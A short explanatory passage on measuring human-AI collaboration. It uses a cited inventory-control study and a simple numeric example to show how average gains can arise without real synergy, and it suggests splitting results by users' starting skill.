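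Average performance can also improve without anyone benefiting from the collaboration itself. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) found that people who managed stock with a language model's help outperformed both people without one and full automation, but it explains why such a result may not mean that people and AI achieved more together. Suppose half the users score 60 alone, the other half score 80, and the AI scores 70. If the weaker users copy the AI and the stronger ones ignore it, the average is 75, compared with 70 for people alone and 70 for the AI alone. But no one has scored higher than the better of their own solo score and the AI's. To detect this, evaluators should report results separately for people who were strong and weak at the start.
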